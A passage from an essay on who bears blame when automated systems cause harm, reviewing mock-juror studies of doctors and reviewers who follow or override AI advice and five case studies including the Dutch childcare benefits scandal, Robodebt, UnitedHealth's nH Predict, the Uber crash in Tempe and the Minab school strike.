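| Awad and colleagues | A human and a machine sharing a car, both at fault | Human rated higher by 3 to 17 points out of 100 |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A person with an AI partner and a person with a human colleague | More responsibility for the person with the AI, by 7 to 14 points |
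| Stuart and Kneer | A human, a company and a robot, each acting alone | Human and company about equal, robot lower when harm occurred |
| Carro and Lagnado, original roles | A user with a harmless goal and an AI that chose a crime | AI blamed more, by 24 to 33 points |
| Carro and Lagnado, swapped roles | A human and an AI in the same role | Human blamed more, by 20 to 40 points |

The machine got more blame than the human when it alone had done something wrong, but the human usually got more when both made comparable mistakes. A caseworker who approves a wrong recommendation has made a mistake comparable to the model's, so she should expect to be blamed at least as much as the model.

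Stuart and Kneer varied what Jarvis knew, but Jarvis was not checking a machine. None of these experiments varied how much time a person had to check a machine's work, which would test the moral crumple zone more directly. Researchers could tell half the participants that the loan officer had five minutes per file and the other half that she had an hour. If the blame hardly changed, Elish's claim would be much stronger. The experiments also didn't ask people to choose between blaming a reviewer and blaming her employer. People were as willing to blame Jarvis the company as Jarvis the employee, so they might well blame the city if someone mentioned it.

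### Doctors who disagree with the AI

Studies of mock jurors judging doctors come closer to the reviewer's position, because a doctor can accept or reject an AI system's recommendation. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a doctor who harmed a cancer patient with a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either followed the advice or given the other dose. On a scale from 1 to 7, 1,356 US adults rated whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

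In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 1,202 US adults. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | 2020 survey, AI recommended it | 2020 survey, AI recommended the other | 2023 survey, AI recommended it | 2023 survey, AI recommended the other |
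|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For either dose, agreeing with the AI added 1.22 points in the 2020 survey and 0.42 in the later one. Giving the standard dose added less, 0.68 and 0.29 points respectively. The benefit of agreeing with the AI persisted, but shrank to about a third of its original size. The two surveys were not identical, so changing attitudes to AI may explain only part of the drop.

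German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors. These doctors rated a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose 6.07 if the AI had recommended it and 5.31 if it hadn't. For the standard dose, the AI's support made no clear difference. An AI recommendation may therefore protect a doctor most when she departs from normal practice.

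Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9 percent sided against the radiologist over the brain bleed when the AI had found it, compared with 50 percent when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 percent.

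Some of that extra blame may be fair, since a warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are wrong. When participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share siding against the radiologist for the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. Medicine@Brown (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, the share also fell, from half to one-third, once people knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

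Blame also depended on how many times the radiologist had read the scan. *Medical malpractice and AI*, from Radiology Business, reports that in a follow-up published in March 2026, 75 percent of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who had read the scan once and 53 percent with one who had read it twice. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, gives a sample of 282. The researchers did not test why the second reading reduced blame.

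### Agreeing with the model to stay out of trouble

If people blame a reviewer more for a mistake made against the model's advice, she has a reason to follow advice she doubts. Suppose she cares only about avoiding blame, and takes the brain bleed figures as her guide: a 73 percent chance of blame if she overrules the model and is wrong, and 50 percent if she agrees and is wrong. Let q be the probability, in her view, that the model is wrong. Agreeing is safer for her when

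0.50q < 0.73(1 − q),

which is true whenever q is below about 59 percent.

If wrongly stopping a benefit is as bad as wrongly paying one, a caseworker who protects herself does limited damage. She should overrule a recommendation to stop when she sees more than a 50 percent chance that the household qualifies, but she waits until 59 percent, so she errs only between the two. The damage is much greater if the city considers wrongly stopping a benefit nine times as bad as wrongly paying one. She should then overrule the model above 10 percent, but she would still wait until 59 percent, and many entitled households in that range would lose their income.

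Those percentages come from mock jurors judging radiologists, and people could judge caseworkers in a benefits office differently. The calculation also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely to be discovered. A claimant who wrongly loses her income is probably more likely to complain than one who is wrongly paid, which would push a caseworker who wants to avoid blame towards overriding.

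Some evidence suggests that professionals feel this pressure. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Medicine* worried about their legal position if their assessment differed from the AI's. Agreeing with the AI may not feel safe either. One psychiatrist expected that a patient's suicide would still be the psychiatrist's fault if the doctor had simply trusted the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, likewise finds a legal risk both in following wrong advice and in rejecting correct advice.

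Whether reviewers act on the incentive is much less clear. The mock-juror studies measured the reactions of people judging a doctor, and the interviews recorded doctors' worries. Neither observed anyone approving a recommendation they believed was wrong. The research on American courts showed that judges often override risk scores, so fear of blame can't always keep people from overriding a model. Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that drivers could learn not to correct a machine's mistake so that the machine gets the blame.

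Caseworkers might approve a model's recommendations because they fear blame for overriding it or because they have automation bias, and either would produce the same high approval rate. To distinguish the two, the benefits office could ask caseworkers for their own view before showing them the recommendation, then tell half of them that managers will see who overrode the model. If that half dropped their own view more often than the others, fear of blame would be the likely reason.

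The office could also make it safer to disagree with the model by telling anyone who investigates a mistake how often the model is wrong. The review recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, and that they not give the advice itself as the reason.

### Courts, employers and deserved blame

Most mock jurors in these studies read a short description and answered alone, whereas a real jury hears experts from both sides, receives instructions from a judge and discusses the case before deciding. Tobia and colleagues also point out that many malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Real cases may soon offer better evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible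 factor.

How employers will assign blame is even harder to predict from these results. A manager who disciplines a caseworker may know her record and may also want to draw attention away from the caseload. The participants had no such knowledge or motive, and they rated blame on sliders instead of deciding whether someone kept her job.

Ratings of responsibility can't establish what anyone deserves. Participants in the lending studies divided responsibility without knowing what the loan officer had read, how long she had to decide, or whether she could have refused the AI's suggestion. Their average answer reflects a widespread reaction, so it would be the same whether she had been careful or careless.

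## Who answered in five documented failures

Courts and official inquiries can demand the emails and records that survey participants never see. They have done so, with mixed success, after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt scheme, an American insurer's use of a tool called nH Predict, and a fatal crash involving an Uber test car. A fifth inquiry, into a missile strike on an Iranian school, has not published its findings.

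The questions are the same as for the benefits office. What did the system output, and who acted on it? Who could have stopped the action, and what did they know? Who was sanctioned, and who was compensated?

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration pays part of working parents' childcare costs. From 2013 it used a learned model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The country's data protection authority found that the model used non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that staff were not told why an application had scored highly. They could not tell whether the score was high because of a missing document or a foreign passport.

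A high score led only to an investigation. The rule that officials applied afterwards ruined families. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay the whole €10,000. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of families because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, without needing a score for each family. A better model would have spared some parents an investigation, but the same repayment rule would have applied to a parent with a missing receipt.

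Many people could have stopped this. Parliament had passed a strict law, ministers wanted a crackdown on fraud, and the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, criticised the treatment of 232 families. The same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax administration, wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly in those cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020.

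In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The committee had little trouble saying what each had done wrong, although so many institutions had contributed that the case looks like the problem of many hands.

The government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election, and Mark Rutte then returned as prime minister. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and later €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist. These fines moved money from one part of the state to another. Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000 from the state, and can claim more if they lost more. Few of the individuals who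 had made or defended the decisions faced any formal penalty.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule, not machine learning, to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving income support. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the report was right, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

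Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the 13 fortnights in which she claims support. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the rule implies that she failed to report A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. The tax record and the arithmetic are correct, but an annual average can't show what she earned in a particular fortnight, and better tax data would not fix that. Because the department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, she might also have needed payslips from an employer she had left five years earlier.

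The rule was also unlawful. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was separate and responsible for policy, obtained legal advice that averaging might not comply with social security law. On 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The planners had expected 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion.

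The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation, the kind of outside check the benefits claimant would want. But in April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it after a pause. It continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the legislation.

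The Ombudsman had based that conclusion on bad information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 as they prepared the cabinet submission. The truth might not have ended the scheme in 2017, but the case exposes a weakness in Green's proposal for institutional oversight, since a council or watchdog that relies on an agency's account of itself can approve an unlawful system in good faith.

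Lawyers also had chances to object. Other legal advice, from the firm Clayton Utz, never got beyond a draft. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the Social Services secretary said she did not learn of this advice until November 2019.

### Eleven years of consequences

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter.

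The anti-corruption body at first decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a former High Court judge reconsidered the referrals. After hearing from more than 40 witnesses, investigators concluded in 2026 that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. They cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. According to Canberra Daily's *Secret robodebt scandal report made public* (2026), they blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to see that officials' advice was misleading.

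The findings against Withnell and Wilson rest on the balance of probabilities. The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. Inquiries can often compel answers, and the law often protects witnesses by keeping those answers out of a later prosecution. This can be a sensible arrangement for people who mostly want to know what happened, but it may make punishment harder.

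A separate disciplinary inquiry found many more breaches. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* reports that 12 current and former officials, including former heads of agencies, had broken the code of conduct 97 times. The four who still worked for the public service received sanctions ranging from reprimands to demotions, while those who had resigned or retired received none. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials. Without such a rule, an official who expects to lose a disciplinary case has a good reason to leave first.

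The people the scheme pursued have done better in court. The government cancelled or refunded debts that relied on averaging, and paid about A$112 million in 2022 under an initial class action settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that a court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 claimants will share it, or A$3,800 each on average. Some will wait until at least mid-2028 because the administrator has to assess their losses individually.

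Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, told reporters that the government took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She could not afford medical care for her daughter. She called the lack of consequences for those involved "grossly disappointing but not surprising". A refund and compensation address part of her complaint. But the sanctions were light for a scheme that recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people and that Canberra Daily links to several suicides.

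For automated decisions, the Royal Commission recommended a clear way to seek review, a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. These measures are close to what the benefits claimant needs, and they apply whether the rule came from a programmer or from training data.

### When a length-of-stay forecast ends cover

nH Predict forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It compares her with about six million other patients in a database. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, built the tool. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare.

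A forecast like this can be perfectly accurate about a group of patients and still be a poor reason to stop paying for one of them. Suppose half of all patients with a certain fracture need more than 17 days in a nursing home. If an insurer ends everyone's cover on day 17, it cuts off half of them too early. The forecast would help with planning beds and staff, but before ending a patient's cover, someone has to find out whether she can go home.

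The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* allege that UnitedHealth let a forecast determine how much rehabilitation it covered. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that Lokken, whose case is the lead one, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, also cites reporting that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

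If that target applied to each patient, a 20-day forecast would have left an employee less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to an average over many patients, the employee could have extended some stays and shortened others. Either way, the target would be hard to reconcile with the condition that reviewers should face no penalty for departing from the model.

Since 2023, UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps staff and families plan care but does not make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The parties therefore disagree about who or what turned the forecast into a coverage decision.

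The best-known number in the dispute is an alleged "90 percent error rate" from the complaint, which says that about 90 percent of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with the other 99,800 denials untested. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 percent. But the unappealed denials can't all be counted as correct, since many people that ill have neither the energy nor the help to appeal. Potter reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12 percent of denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals.

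In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the claims but let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, in Becker's, explains that both concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company wanted to exchange evidence about only the named plaintiffs at first, but the court refused in September 2025.

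UnitedHealth continued to resist the plaintiffs' discovery demands in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a wide range of documents, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. They include internal records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's page on *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The order gives the plaintiffs a chance to prove their claims but does not rule on them.

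The parties also disagree about money. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because they were promised one way of reviewing claims and got another. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs say it raised this defence more than a year too late. If the defence succeeds, it could reduce the damages without anyone finding out who decided to end Lokken's cover.

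No court has yet found that UnitedHealth used the forecast unlawfully. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began and more than five years after Lokken's injury.

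### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if anything went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious crashes, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 miles an hour, a car covers more than 100 metres in that time, and hard braking on a dry road should stop it in roughly a quarter of that distance. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from scratch. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a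 crosswalk.

The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed its response. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because the system raised too many false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. As with the benefits office's threshold, Uber was choosing which mistakes to risk. It accepted greater danger in real emergencies in return for fewer needless stops, and relied on Vasquez to intervene when the software did not act in time.

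Investigators found that the Uber operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and that she looked up about a second before the crash. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the show and had been checking work messages. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak supervision of its operators and too little effort to counter the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Managers could have checked the video of their operators but rarely did.

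Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. A county attorney concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state within days of the crash, and the company sold its self-driving division in 2020. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum less than two weeks after her death.

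This looks only partly like a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was at fault in a way that a caseworker who reads as much as five minutes allow is not, and the official inquiry set out Uber's failings in detail. The unfairness is that Vasquez spent almost three years under a criminal charge, while nobody who chose the one-second delay or removed the second operator was charged. Prosecutors can prove much more easily that one person was looking at a phone than that one executive caused a weak safety culture, which explains how a company can be known to have contributed to a death without any of its managers answering for it in court.

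### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). According to press reports, at least 120 of the dead were children.

Much of what the public knows about AI's role comes from unnamed officials. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the military's Maven system, which uses Palantir's software, helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials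 involved in an internal review also mentioned old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline overstates AI's role, because AI was one cause among several and the Pentagon had not published the review. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike on Minab* (2026) states that US officials knew within hours that US forces were responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media, but it attributes this claim to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Several of these reports appear to be based on the same Bloomberg article, so their agreement adds little independent support.

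*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir denies its software was to blame and says there is no evidence that it was. Palantir could be right even if Maven recommended the school, because a program given an old record of a military site can process it exactly as its developers intended and still put children in danger. The denial does not settle who was supposed to check the age of the record, or whether the software made its age obvious.

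Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, also said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Neither remark shows what that person saw, how long they had or whether anyone had warned them. If Amodei's statement is accurate, Anthropic cannot explain what part, if any, its model played in the deaths, because the military holds the records.

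The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the Iran school strike. The results were still unreleased by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the military also delayed a related intelligence review. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. It also reports that the military's regional command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

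Using AI to compare a target list with recent imagery might well prevent another such strike. But while the cause remains secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the new procedures address it. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a serious finding but not a conviction.

According to the reports from Minab, people kept the intelligence files, cut the staff who protect civilians and approved the strike. This differs from the case Sparrow feared, in which a weapon chose its own targets and no one could be responsible for the deaths it caused. If the reports are right, an investigator with access to records that the victims' families cannot see should be able to find people who have to answer for the strike.

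### Hidden or unenforced

| | Dutch benefits | Robodebt | nH Predict | Tempe | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A risk score for each application | An averaged income for each fortnight | A forecast of days of care | A predicted path for the pedestrian | Reportedly a recommended target |
| Who turned it into an act | Officials who investigated and reclaimed benefits | The department that demanded repayment | Disputed: the tool or clinical staff | Uber's software, with no driver intervening in time | US forces, with a human reportedly making the final decision |
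| Who could have stopped it | Ministers, parliament, judges and senior officials | Ministers and senior officials, some of whom knew of the legal advice | UnitedHealth | The driver and Uber's managers | Commanders and intelligence staff, but what they knew is unpublished |
| Sanctions | Government resigned, agency fined, no prosecution | Four employees disciplined, two corruption findings, no prosecution of the two | None from the lawsuit so far | Driver on probation, company's testing suspended | None publicly known |
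| Compensation | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent | Refunds, A$112 million and a further A$475 million | None from the lawsuit so far | Private settlement with family members | None publicly known |
| Responsibility | Hidden, then known and mostly unenforced against individuals | Hidden, then known and weakly enforced | Unresolved, with much of the evidence held by the company | Known, and enforced mainly against the driver | Hidden |

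None of the five is a clear case of absent responsibility. In the Dutch and Australian scandals, someone inside the government had documented the problem years before the public learned of it. In Tempe, crash investigators published the company's failings, but prosecutors charged only the driver. The nH Predict entry could still change in either direction. For example, a trial might show that doctors made every decision on proper grounds.

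These cases are poor evidence of how common responsibility gaps are. Each became famous because the harm was terrible or somebody had plainly behaved badly, and both make an inquiry more likely. If a model cut off a few hundred households through an error that no reasonable person could have caught, there might be no whistleblower, lawsuit or report.

The five failures also don't show that automation made things worse than people would have. The Dutch repayment rule was cruel when a person applied it by hand, and human drivers kill pedestrians too. Robodebt shows that such a failure doesn't require machine learning, since a spreadsheet could have done the averaging. To learn how often people get no answer, researchers would have to start with a random sample of stopped payments, refused claims and rejected applications, including those nobody complained about, and find out what happened when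 each person asked why.
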